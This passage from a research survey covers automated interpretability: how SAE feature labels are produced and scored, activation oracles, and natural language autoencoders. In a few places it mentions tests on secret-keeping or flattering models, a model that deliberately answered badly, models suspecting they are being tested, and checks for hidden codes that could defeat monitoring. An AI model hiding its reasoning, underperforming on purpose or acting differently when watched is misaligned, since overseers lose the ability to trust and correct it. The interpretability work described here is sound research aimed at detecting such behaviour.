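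Automatic labelling began with single neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 texts on which a GPT-2 neuron was active and had it write a short explanation. They scored the explanation by simulation. A model given only the explanation predicts how active the neuron is at each token of other texts, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

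Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAE features. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. Run the model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Collect 32-token excerpts with activity, mark the active tokens and note the strengths.
3. Ask a language model for a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.
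4. Give the description and some new excerpts to a scorer, which is also a language model.

Detection and fuzzing give the scorer an easier task than simulation does. In detection, it identifies which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given excerpts with some tokens marked and checks whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. Both methods are far cheaper than simulation. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated in July 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, against roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. But the scores don't all measure the same thing. Over 600 features, fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.70 with simulation scores, and detection scores only 0.44.

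*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, also from 2023, tested the original neuron labels by checking whether each neuron was active on all the texts its label describes and on no others. Even the labels to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts named.

### Too broad and too narrow

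EleutherAI's example of how labels go wrong is a feature active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that in a corpus of 1,000,000 tokens "stop" occurs 1,000 times, 60 of them after "don't" and 40 after "won't". The feature is active at those 100 positions and nowhere else. With these invented counts, each of two faulty labels gets its own two-by-two block:

| Label and prediction | Feature active | Feature inactive |
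|---|---|---|
| "The word 'stop'": active | 100 | 900 |
| "The word 'stop'": inactive | 0 | 999,000 |
| "'Stop' after 'don't'": active | 60 | 0 |
| "'Stop' after 'don't'": inactive | 40 | 999,900 |

The broad label covers every case in which the feature is active, so its recall is 100%, but nine out of ten of its predictions of activity are false, so its precision is 10%. The narrow label has a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%. The feature itself carries 13.3 bits of information. The broad label carries 10.0 bits, 3.3 fewer than the feature, while the narrow label carries 14.0, which is more than the feature supports.

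Suppose a scorer that makes no mistakes tests both labels the usual way, on 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 random ones that don't. The common summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups. Only about 3 in 100 random excerpts of 32 tokens contain a "stop" on which the feature is inactive. The broad label therefore gets 100% on the first group and 97% on the second, for a balanced accuracy of 98.5%, even though it is wrong nine times out of ten in actual use. The narrow label gets 60% and 100%, for a balanced accuracy of 80%.

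Suppose someone then makes the test harder by choosing 100 inactive excerpts, 40 of which contain "stop". The broad label still scores 100% on the active excerpts but only 60% on the inactive ones, so its average drops to 80%. The narrow label's average is still 80%, so the averages alone don't show which label to tighten and which to widen.

Reporting the two halves separately would help. *FADE* (2025) goes further and uses four measures: clarity, faithfulness, responsiveness and purity. It found that methods built around a single measure often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) defines clarity as whether a language model can use the label to write text that activates the feature, and faithfulness as whether the label captures what the feature does to the model's output. Responsiveness and purity both compare how well texts match the label with how active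 the feature is on them.

EleutherAI acknowledges that its scores favor recall and that random counterexamples are a weak check on precision, a problem that gets worse as features become rarer. This makes it harder to show that SAE labels are fine-grained, because the standard test is least able to detect a broad label on the most specific features.

An obvious fix is to use counterexamples that resemble the texts that activate the feature. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* says that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and searches for inactive sentences similar to the active ones. McCann instead proposes comparing neighbouring features, using texts that activate one but not the other. A label that fits both features equally well, such as "plural nouns", would score about 0.5, the same as guessing. McCann estimates that this method costs roughly 32 times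 as much as detection, and it is still a proposal without results.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Narrow labels usually come from the choice of texts in the second step. Suppose the "stop" feature has a strength of 6 to 10 after "don't" and 2 to 5 after "won't". The twenty strongest excerpts will all contain "don't", and a labeller who sees only those will reasonably write "'stop' after 'don't'". If the test excerpts also come from the top of the range, the label gets a perfect score.

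Paulo and colleagues observed this pattern in real features. Labels written from the strongest examples were more concise and specific, and better at rejecting inactive texts in detection, but they fitted weaker activations badly. Labels written from examples of all strengths scored higher on average, though some were too broad to be informative. A label's specificity therefore depends partly on how the examples were sampled, and one pipeline's labels may look more specific than another's simply because its labeller saw only the strongest examples.

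### Passing the test without the label

A more basic problem with the scores is that a fuzzing test can be passed without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their labels. Excerpts where a feature is active are nearly always cut so that the most active token is in the middle. Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Over 500 random GPT-2 features, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label.

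Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software. If the marks in the inactive excerpts were at random positions, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead would no longer be statistically clear. But another rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969. The data from Bills and colleagues have a similar flaw, because each file starts with the texts that activate the neuron most strongly. Predicting activity on the first five texts and none on the rest gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

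The labels still carry information about their features. Chen found no sign that the language models were using the middle-token shortcut, although only 16 test items per model could have revealed it. On newly cut text without the shortcut, one commercial model reached a simulation score of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. However, a high score in the older tests isn't good evidence of how much information the labels carry.

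### Labels from what a feature does

Some features make little sense as descriptions of the input. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. A label based on those tokens, "various function words and punctuation marks", would fit a large share of any English text. The feature raises the probability of "her", "she" and "herself" as the next word, so "promotes female pronouns" is a much more specific label.

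A researcher can find such effects by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for each token. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) calls this VocabProj. In the paper's other method, TokenChange, the researcher amplifies the feature and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then writes a label from the list of tokens.

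Paulo and colleagues score output labels by intervention. They let the model write some text normally and some with the feature turned up, and measure how much likelier the label seems to a scorer after the altered text:

score = average log p(label | altered text) − average log p(label | normal text)

SAE features scored higher than random directions, and many features that scored poorly on the input side scored well here. One of them made the model write words related to reputation, although its detection score was only 0.6.

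For features like these, output labels are more specific, but they also provide a different kind of information. A reader who sees "promotes female pronouns" on a list of active features learns something about the next word but very little about the text so far.

### Labels from experiments

*SAGE* (2025) divides the work of labeling a feature among four language models. The first proposes several labels based on texts that strongly activate the feature, and the second writes sentences to test them. The third checks how active the feature is on those sentences, and the fourth accepts, rejects or refines the labels. The process repeats until the fourth model accepts a label.

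With the "stop" feature, the test writer could try "they won't stop" and "please stop". If the feature activated on "they won't stop", the narrow label would be too narrow, and if it did not activate on "please stop", the broad label would be too broad. This agentic approach is a direct way to get the boundaries right, but it checks only the boundaries that the test writer thinks of. It also needs several model calls per round for each feature, so a dictionary of 100,000 features would need hundreds of thousands of calls per round.

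### Labels straight from the vector

It is also possible to skip the texts. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own SAE features. They insert a feature's direction into the prompt as if it were a word, and train the model to produce the Neuronpedia label. On held-out features the results, on a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation, were:

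| Source of the label | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Trained model, two ways of training | 45.1 and 45.6 |
| The Neuronpedia label itself | 43.3 |
| Untrained model, best of five attempts | 36.4 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 33.7 |

The model's labels score about two points higher than the Neuronpedia labels it learned from. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the Neuronpedia labels, which is plausible, since a model can't learn errors that have no connection with the feature's direction. Training on only 0.8% of the features was enough to reach 80% of the final simulation score. The lead is small, however, and broad labels can also do well on this score. Li and colleagues had also trained their simulator on Neuronpedia labels, so it may favour labels in that style.

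*SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026) trains Google's Gemma 3 models to label sparse features. It adds a feature's direction to the model's vectors at the last four tokens of a fixed prompt, and trains only the layers above the one where the direction is added. A judge model then checks whether each new label agrees with Neuronpedia's. For the best version, with 27 billion parameters and 48,000 training labels, the labels agreed for 52.3% of 1,000 unseen features and 56.1% of another 1,000 that had passed a stricter quality check. Without training, the same model's labels agreed for less than 2% of either set.

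The judge accepts labels that are broader or narrower than the reference. "Animals" would pass for "border collies", so a model that always named the general category could score very well. The paper includes some cases where the new label is narrower. One feature is always most active on the token "forever". Neuronpedia labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model labels it "forever". But these are selected examples, and the training setup limits labels to 15 tokens.

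Both projects have shown that labels can take less compute to produce. Once trained, the model needs one short prompt per feature instead of a pass over a large corpus, and the *SAEVerbalizer* model also worked on a second SAE at the same layer without retraining. Neither project has shown that its labels are more specific. The best evidence for greater specificity comes from *SAEExplainer* (2026), a similar method with a better-designed test. Human annotators were given a label and two texts with similar meanings, and had to pick the one that activated the feature. *SAEExplainer* reports that its labels helped annotators more than labels from other methods did. However, its developers ran the comparison themselves, and the result depends a good deal on how similar the two texts were.

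### Features without labels

A vague label may accurately describe a vague feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test whether a feature itself is vague without using its label. A person or a language model sees five excerpts, four of which activate the same feature at similar strength, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

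On 56 features from SAEs trained on a very small model, SmolLM2 135M, people were right 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations. One feature in three scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Most of these features therefore have something in common that people can recognize, whether or not anyone has put it into words. (The people were the two researchers themselves.)

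Paulo and Belrose also compared these results with ordinary label scores. When a language model did the odd-one-out test, its results had a correlation of 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Squaring these correlations gives the shared variation, about 55% for fuzzing and 35% for detection. On a rough reading, around half of the differences in fuzzing scores reflect how clear the feature is, and the rest reflect the quality of the label, chance, and differences between the tasks.

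The test measures whether a feature has a recognizable meaning, but it is a poor measure of how narrow that meaning is. The odd one out is a text that activates some other feature, usually an unrelated one, so even a very broad feature can score well.

A variation of this test bears more closely on the choice between broad and narrow labels. All five excerpts activate the feature, but one comes from a different band of activation strength. When four excerpts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time. This suggests that strong and weak activations of the same feature often look different. When they do, a label that fits the strong ones tightly will fail on the weak ones, however carefully it is written.

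The features themselves can be much more to blame. *SAEVerbalizer* reports a manual check of 200 random features from an SAE with about 262,000 features on layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. Correcting every wrong label would raise the share of features with a clear pattern and an accurate label only from 11.5% to 22.5%. Some of the 155 may make sense only through their effect on the output, which this check would miss. The results still differ sharply from Paulo and Belrose's, perhaps partly because spotting the odd one out is easier than naming a pattern. But the SAEs also differ in size, design and underlying model, and nobody has run both checks on the same one.

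## How free-text explanations are made and what sets their level of detail

Li and colleagues label a feature directly from its direction by putting the direction into a prompt in place of a word. Free-text methods do the same with a whole activation, and the model then either answers a question about the activation or describes it without being asked one. In both cases, people decide much of the level of detail in advance, through the question they ask or the texts they train the model to imitate.

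### Putting an activation into a prompt

A language model's layers process whatever vectors they receive, so a researcher can write a prompt with a placeholder token and replace the placeholder's vector with an activation from another text.

An untrained model makes little sense of such a prompt, because an activation from the middle of a model doesn't resemble the vectors that normally stand for words. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, therefore trained a model to answer open-ended questions about activations. The method of Pan and colleagues has four steps:

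1. Put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, in front of an ordinary conversation.
2. Have a GPT model write questions about the instruction, with answers.
3. Run the target model on the conversation and record its activations.
4. Insert the activations into the prompt of a copy of the target model, add a question, and train the copy to give the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print one item from the dataset, in which a user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer is that it presents logical paradoxes involving quantum mechanics, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". This answer names the topic but doesn't describe the paradox, and its last words would fit almost any lively conversation. A model trained on many such answers will learn to write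 at the same level of detail.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained the same kind of model on more varied data and tested it on tasks unlike its training. Their oracle takes one or more activations, each at its own placeholder, along with the layer number and a question. They don't replace the placeholder's vector. They add the activation to it, early in the oracle's stack of layers:

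h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the vector already at the placeholder, v is the activation, and the double bars mean length. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), the formula shrinks v to (0, 5) and adds it to h, giving (3, 9). Every activation is therefore scaled to the length of the placeholder's own vector before it is added. This lets the oracle accept vectors from many sources, but the oracle can't distinguish two activations that differ only in length, a difference that a list of features with strengths can show.

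### What oracles train on

The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues learn from three kinds of data, and each teaches a different level of detail:

| Training data | Typical question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to an assistant (from LatentQA) | What is the assistant's tone? | "Formal and professional" |
| Seven classification datasets | Is this sentiment positive? | Yes or no |
| Ordinary text and conversations | Can you predict the previous 12 tokens? | The tokens themselves |

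The number of tokens in the last row varies from 1 to 20. Most of the roughly one million examples are of this kind, which can be made from any text without anyone having to write the answers. They also teach the finest detail of the three kinds, since the answer is the exact wording, but that detail is about the text near the activation, which a user can usually read anyway. None of the three kinds requires a careful account of what the model is doing.

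*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to disprove, and that when the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles gave confident but made-up answers.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) blame much of the vagueness on the LatentQA data. Its questions are often about details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain, so the model being trained can only guess or stay general. To replace this data, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations.

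Switching to this dataset, with no other changes, raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310 on the team's own test suite, where 0 is chance. With further changes, including more layers and a stronger injection, it reached 0.435. On the test of whether answers are concrete, the score rose from 0.076 to 0.205. These scores are still low, and Bauer and colleagues caution that the language models grading the answers are noisy. But the comparison shows that the same kind of oracle can give vaguer or more specific answers depending on the answers it was trained on.

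### How the question sets the grain

The user of an oracle can ask a question that does not specify how detailed the answer should be. For example, for a task that required comparing two versions of a model, Karvonen and colleagues asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?"

A yes-or-no question, by contrast, already contains the detail. Suppose a user asks whether the text concerns the Joseon dynasty, which is true at 400 of the million positions in the invented corpus. A reliable "yes" then carries 11.3 bits. If the oracle says "yes" at all 400 and, by mistake, at 1% of the other positions, it adds 9,996 false answers. A "yes" is then right about once in 26 times and carries only 6.6 bits. The exchange looks equally specific in both cases because the user's question named the Joseon dynasty.

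Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on LatentQA data and found that simply rewording a question, without changing its subject, moved scores by about 10 points in either direction. In one test, a model deliberately answered badly for safety reasons, and they asked the oracle either "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question includes a reason that the oracle only has to confirm or reject, so part of the shift may come from the different kind of answer it requires. They add that their training was minimal and used a single narrow set of questions.

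To account for the effect of wording, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of their tests on secret-keeping models and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts. Their results for those tests therefore apply to a user who has found a good wording.

Bauer and colleagues found that some of the sensitivity to phrasing comes from how researchers score yes-or-no answers. Oracles built on the Qwen model tend to say "no" regardless of the question. On one test for flattery, an oracle was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. But when they measured how strongly the oracle leaned towards "yes", a case with flattery scored higher than a case without it 83% of the time. The oracle had usable information from the activation that didn't show in its one-word answers. Scores based on how strongly it leaned towards "yes" also changed much less with phrasing.

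### The two halves of a natural language autoencoder

An NLA's verbalizer is a language model of the same design as the target model. It always gets the same prompt rather than a user's question. The prompt presents it as a meticulous AI researcher, with instructions to write an explanation made up of four or five text snippets. The activation replaces the vector of one special token in that prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to one fixed length, so the verbalizer gets no information about the original length. They make the fixed length large, and suspect that this helps the vector pass through the early layers mostly unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it.

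The reconstructor is a shorter copy of the target model. If the NLA reads layer 30, the reconstructor has only the first 30 layers. It receives the explanation inside a fixed prompt that asks for a summary, and a learned linear map turns its vector at the last token into a guess at the original activation. The goal for both halves is to make the average error small:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the activation and ĥ is its reconstruction, and the average runs over many activations and over the explanations the verbalizer might write for each. The formula has no term for whether an explanation is in English, true or readable.

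### From imitation to reinforcement learning

If training starts with two plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. In early experiments, some runs began producing garbled text even as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose. The reconstructor can therefore learn to use text that people can't read, and the objective alone doesn't produce explanations at any level of detail.

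The developers therefore begin with a supervised warm start. They cut off text snippets at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same text and summarizes what a language model would be attending to at that point. The verbalizer then learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post, puts the number of snippets at about 500,000. After this stage, FVE is around 0.3 to 0.4, even though Claude wrote the summaries without access to any activations.

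Reinforcement learning follows, and it needs no more summaries. Each training step has three parts:

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activations from the explanations and adjusts its weights to reduce its error.
3. The verbalizer adjusts its weights so that explanations with a small error become more likely.

Suppose the model writes four explanations of one activation, with squared errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The average is 0.4, so training makes the explanation with an error of 0.3 more likely and the one with an error of 0.5 less likely. The reward applies to the whole explanation, so if the best one contains a good claim about royal annals and a useless one about an exile, both claims become more likely. Training can separate them only over many samples.

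The developers make two changes to the reward, which together give

score = −log ‖h − ĥ‖² − β · KL(verbalizer now ‖ verbalizer after the warm start)

They introduced the logarithm because rare activations with very large errors would otherwise dominate. They no longer consider it necessary because they now scale all activations to the same length. In informal experiments, training without it was slower but gave better-written explanations at the same FVE. The KL term measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start, and β sets the term's weight. The term is meant to keep the text fluent. It also keeps the verbalizer close to the format of the summaries Claude wrote for the warm start, and the explanations still have short paragraphs with bold headings at the end of training.

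By then FVE has risen to between 0.6 and 0.8. An increase from 0.35 to 0.7 cuts the unexplained variance from 65% to 30%, so reinforcement learning removes more than half of the error left after imitation. FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of steps adds about the same amount.

### A similar method with a different start

Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently arrived at nearly the same design. The method also pairs a text-writing model with a reconstructor and uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift. It explains activations from Qwen3-8B in texts of 128 tokens.

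The biggest difference is in the first stage. Chalnev's text-writing model is first trained on about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and token prediction, with no summaries to imitate. The drift penalty compares it with the original Qwen model, so it doesn't enforce any particular description format. The outputs are mostly guesses at the text around the activation. For example, in a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, the description at the word "She" has Sarah giving away marbles, which is the right kind of event but the wrong person and objects.

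Chalnev suspects that reinforcement learning reinforces whatever kind of text the model learned to write in the first stage. On this view, a model that starts by writing descriptions will keep writing them, because its partner model learns to rebuild activations from descriptions, and the same goes for a model that starts by guessing the text. Both projects fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence for it because they also differ in target model, text length and amount of training. Nobody has compared the two starting points with everything else equal.

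### Where the level of detail comes from

The warm-start prompt is the most direct influence on an NLA's level of detail. It requires Claude to list the four or five features that matter most for predicting the next words, in order of importance, with about 5 to 15 words for each and at most 150 to 200 words in all. The last feature must describe the very end of the text. The prompt also suggests types of feature, such as grammar, genre, style and the direction of an argument, and encourages the use of short quotations as examples. Its developers say it deliberately "leads the witness" and concede that this introduces biases they haven't studied carefully.

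The summary that Claude wrote for the passage about the Joseon annals, for example, has five items of 20 to 37 words each, all over the limit. The first and last both concern completing the word "Joseon". The other three cover the cabinet meeting that comes next in the story, the formal chronicle style, and the ministers' words that the passage will probably quote. The summary leaves out the war minister's name, which occurs in the text, because it hardly helps to predict the next word.

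An NLA explanation derives from such lists, though it may look like a holistic summary of a state. It is a short series of claims, which the warm start ranks by how much they help to predict the next words. A reader can learn what the model is planning ten sentences ahead, or what it thinks of the user, only if the list includes it. Reinforcement learning can change which claims appear, and it doesn't directly reward keeping them in order. When the developers shuffled the paragraphs of finished explanations, FVE fell only slightly, so the first claim is not necessarily the strongest in the activation.

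The limit of under 500 tokens restricts how many claims an explanation can make. It also stops the verbalizer from reproducing the whole input, because the training texts are longer than that. Without a limit, copying the text word for word would work very well for rebuilding the activation, but the result would be too detailed to be useful as an explanation. The verbalizer still copies some text, and occasionally quotes whole sentences correctly.

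Reading one layer at one token limits what an explanation can describe. Chalnev's model usually captured only the words just before the activation, but at a full stop it often gave something like a summary of the sentence. Bauer and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked the original oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation alone and 2.10 from the last 50.

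The training text also affects the level of detail. Chalnev first trained only on English, and a language model that read the resulting descriptions identified a text's language 50.7% of the time in a two-way choice, which is about chance. Adding texts in other languages to the training data raised this to 78.5%. A simple classifier on the activations reached 99.5%, so the activations did encode the language, but during English-only training the descriptions never had to mention it. About 95% of the text for the Claude NLAs resembles ordinary pretraining data, and the rest comes from transcripts of earlier Claude models. These NLAs may well be better at distinguishing kinds of documents than kinds of conversations.

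The objective favors details that account for more of the variance in activations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of the variance comes from the subject of the text, 20% from the likely next word, 15% from the type of document, and 1% from whether the model suspects a test. If these parts lie along perpendicular directions, an explanation that conveys the first three perfectly has an FVE of 0.85, and adding the fourth raises it to 0.86. With a limited number of tokens, the verbalizer usually does better to use them on the subject. Real NLAs do sometimes mention a suspicion of being in a test, so its share of the variance can't be negligible everywhere. But the reward for including a detail depends on how much it changes the vector, which may have little to do with how much a reader wants to know it.

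The same objective can favour details that are too specific. If an activation encodes only that some woman is giving away countable things, a text about Sarah and her marbles may still let the reconstructor produce a vector close to the original, perhaps closer than a general statement would. A wrong name adds little reconstruction error as long as it is the right kind of name.

### One explanation taken apart

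The couplet about the carrot is a complete example. The prompt announces a rhyming couplet, and in the first line he sees a carrot and has to grab it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break after that line. The word "rabbit", which should end the next line, has not appeared yet.

For judging claims, they distinguish themes, named entities and specific details such as alleged quotations. The explanation contains all three:

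| Kind of claim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Theme | Humorous verse with a punchline; children's verse or nonsense poetry; casual amateur writing |
| Entity | A rabbit; a carrot |
| Quoted detail | A header that reads "Foolish poetry!"; a request to fix a poem; a line about a white jacket; "rabbit" as the last word before the line break |

The explanation has five paragraphs, as expected from the warm start, each with a heading of three to six words. The headings alone make a fair list of themes, and the last one describes the end of the text, as the prompt for the summaries required. They are also the least detailed part of the explanation, since one like "Recognizable joke template" would fit a great many texts.

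The entities are much more informative. The explanation mentions the carrot, which is in the prompt, and also the rabbit, the model's probable rhyme, which a reader of the text so far could only guess.

The explanation contains 17 quoted passages, which make up nearly half of its roughly 230 words. It presents about half of these passages as text that has already appeared. None of those is in the prompt, although one is close to its first line. The rest suggest how the poem might continue. The warm start probably contributes to this, because the verbalizer learned to write like Claude, which could quote accurately because it had the text, while the verbalizer has only one vector. The quotations are the most specific claims in the explanation, but they are more useful as examples of the kind of line the activation suggests than as literal quotations.

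"Rabbit" or "rabbits" occurs 13 times. The repetition may help the reconstructor more than a human reader, because it is one of the few ways a text can convey strength, which an SAE gives as a number. That would help explain why compressed explanations have a lower FVE.

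## How the detail in an explanation can be measured

The carrot explanation mentions a rabbit 13 times, and whether that counts as detail depends on the measure. Researchers have used several measures, but none is quite the same as specificity, which is the number of states an explanation rules out.

### Capacity

Capacity is the number of different messages a format allows, expressed in bits. Suppose an SAE has 65,536 features, 64 of which are active. The active set can then be any of

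65,536! / (64! × 65,472!)

selections, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 728. The strengths add to this. At 7 bits each, the figure Ayonrinde and colleagues used for GPT-2, they take another 448 bits, which makes 1,176 in all. A text of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 100,000⁵⁰⁰ forms, or about 8,300 bits. On paper, then, the text has room for seven times as much.

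Neither figure is information that a reader gets. An SAE with random, frozen directions has the same capacity as a trained one of the same size and sparsity, and a verbalizer that wrote random tokens would use all 8,300 bits. Most token sequences aren't English, either. If fluent prose leaves the equivalent of eight equally likely choices at each token (an invented figure), 500 tokens carry 1,500 bits. Some of those bits reflect chance, because the verbalizer samples its words:

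information about the activation = log₂(texts it might write) − log₂(texts it might write for this activation)

If the verbalizer was equally likely to produce any of 2¹⁴⁰⁰ texts for the same activation, only 100 of the 1,500 bits depend on the activation.

A feature list has no sampling noise, but the reader sees only the features' labels. These labels carry fewer bits than the format allows because many features share a label, as McCann found, and related features tend to be active together.

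The number of bits an explanation can hold rarely limits its detail. Identifying one position in a corpus of a million takes 19.9 bits, and both formats can hold many times that. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging explanations in mechanistic interpretability, measures conciseness by the number of bits needed to describe an SAE's active features, and treats fewer as better.

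### Rebuilding the activation from words

A round-trip measure tests how well the activation can be rebuilt from the explanation. Both tools are scored on reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE). An NLA's reconstructor works only from the words of the explanation. An SAE's decoder works from numerical strengths and doesn't use the labels, so its FVE would stay the same even if every label in the dictionary were changed to "plural nouns".

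Testing the labels requires removing the features' true activation strengths. EleutherAI took this approach with an SAE on layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B that has about 131,000 features, around 50 of which are active at a time. Llama 3.1 8B used a feature's label to predict whether the feature was active on the last token of a 32-token text. The researchers planned to feed these predictions to the SAE's decoder in place of the true strengths.

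| Predictor and labels | Active features it identified |
|---|---|
| 8B model, labels from the strongest examples | 34% |
| 8B model, labels from examples of all strengths | 42% |
| 70B model | 44% |
| 8B model, also told each label's fuzzing score | 58% |

The inactive features were a bigger problem. The predictor correctly rejected about 90% of them, but a 10% error rate on 131,000 features gives about 13,000 false alarms, against 50 features that are really active. With a cut-off at 50% confidence, it predicted that 9,000 features were active. These included 40% of the features that really were, so about one prediction in 450 was right. EleutherAI estimates that rejection would have to be at least 99.9% accurate. For features known to be active, the predicted strengths had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real ones.

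Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, rebuilt activations from feature labels in a smaller model, Pythia 160M. They used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but is trained to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. They had Llama 3 8B estimate each feature's strength from its label and the text, then rescaled the estimates so that each feature was active about as often and as strongly as it really is. With the rebuilt vector put back in, the model predicted the next token about as badly as when they replaced the block's output with zeros. An ordinary SAE gave similar results. They attribute this to labels that aren't specific enough, and the arithmetic supports that explanation, since even 99% accuracy on inactive features would give about 320 false alarms for 32 active features.

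This failure can't be compared directly with the NLA's FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, because the tasks differ too much. The predictor had to decide for every feature in the dictionary whether it was active, while someone who reads a feature list is told which ones are. The predictor could also see the source text, which an NLA's reconstructor can't. And the reconstructor has had long training on the kind of text it reads, whereas the predictor was mostly an off-the-shelf model. (EleutherAI tried fine-tuning it, which made it better at rejecting inactive features and worse at finding active ones.) The experiments are good evidence that labels don't specify precisely when their features are active, but they don't show how much can be learned about one activation from a list of its active labels. Measuring that would require training a reconstructor on such lists, which neither project did.

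### Rewriting the explanation

Researchers can learn more from a round trip by altering the text before it reaches the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to look for hidden codes between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered FVE only a little, whereas compressing them to two or three sentences lowered it a lot.

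One way to test how much detail an explanation carries is to translate or compress it, then measure how much less accurately the reconstructor recovers the activation. Translation changes nearly every word but keeps the claims, so a small drop in accuracy means that the reconstructor relies mostly on meaning. Compression keeps only the main claims, so a drop could come from losing either the finer claims or the repetition. It could also occur because short summaries are unlike the text the reconstructor was trained on.

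Changing one claim at a time gives a more exact answer, and a less flattering one. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took a public NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and replaced 1,517 specific claims, one by one, with false alternatives. The score is a cosine similarity, rescaled so that 0 means chance:

score = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations. The unedited explanations scored 0.84. Only 2.1% of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05, and 4.2% by more than 0.02. Paraphrasing again had little effect on the score, but the score fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words.

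Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because, in a control, the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dividing by 0.28, a crude correction, still gives under 8%. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, made similar edits to explanations from a public NLA and counted even small falls in similarity. The original explanation scored higher than the edited one 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that difference could be due to chance.

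These results are compatible with the compression test because a summary removes dozens of details and all the repetition at once, while a single edit may leave the same idea elsewhere in the text. Together they suggest that FVE depends on the overall picture the details create and hardly at all on any particular detail. The details don't even have to be sensible. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an NLA whose warm start used implausible statements. It ended up with nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as normal NLAs, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

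### Why some detail earns nothing

Part of this insensitivity is in the mathematics and would remain with a perfect reconstructor. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give the argument. NLA training scales every activation h to length 1, and the reconstruction u also has length 1. The squared error is then

‖h − u‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² − 2 h·u = 2 − 2 h·u

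where h·u is the dot product, which for vectors of length 1 is their cosine similarity. The reconstructor sees only the text, and several activations may lead the verbalizer to write the same text. Let μ be the average of those activations, weighted by how often each one produces the text. The expected error is 2 − 2 μ·u. It is smallest when u points the same way as μ, and then it equals

2 − 2‖μ‖

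The best possible error depends on the text only through the length of μ. Detail that narrows down the activations without changing their average doesn't lower this error. The same is true if u can have any length, because the best possible error is then 1 − ‖μ‖².

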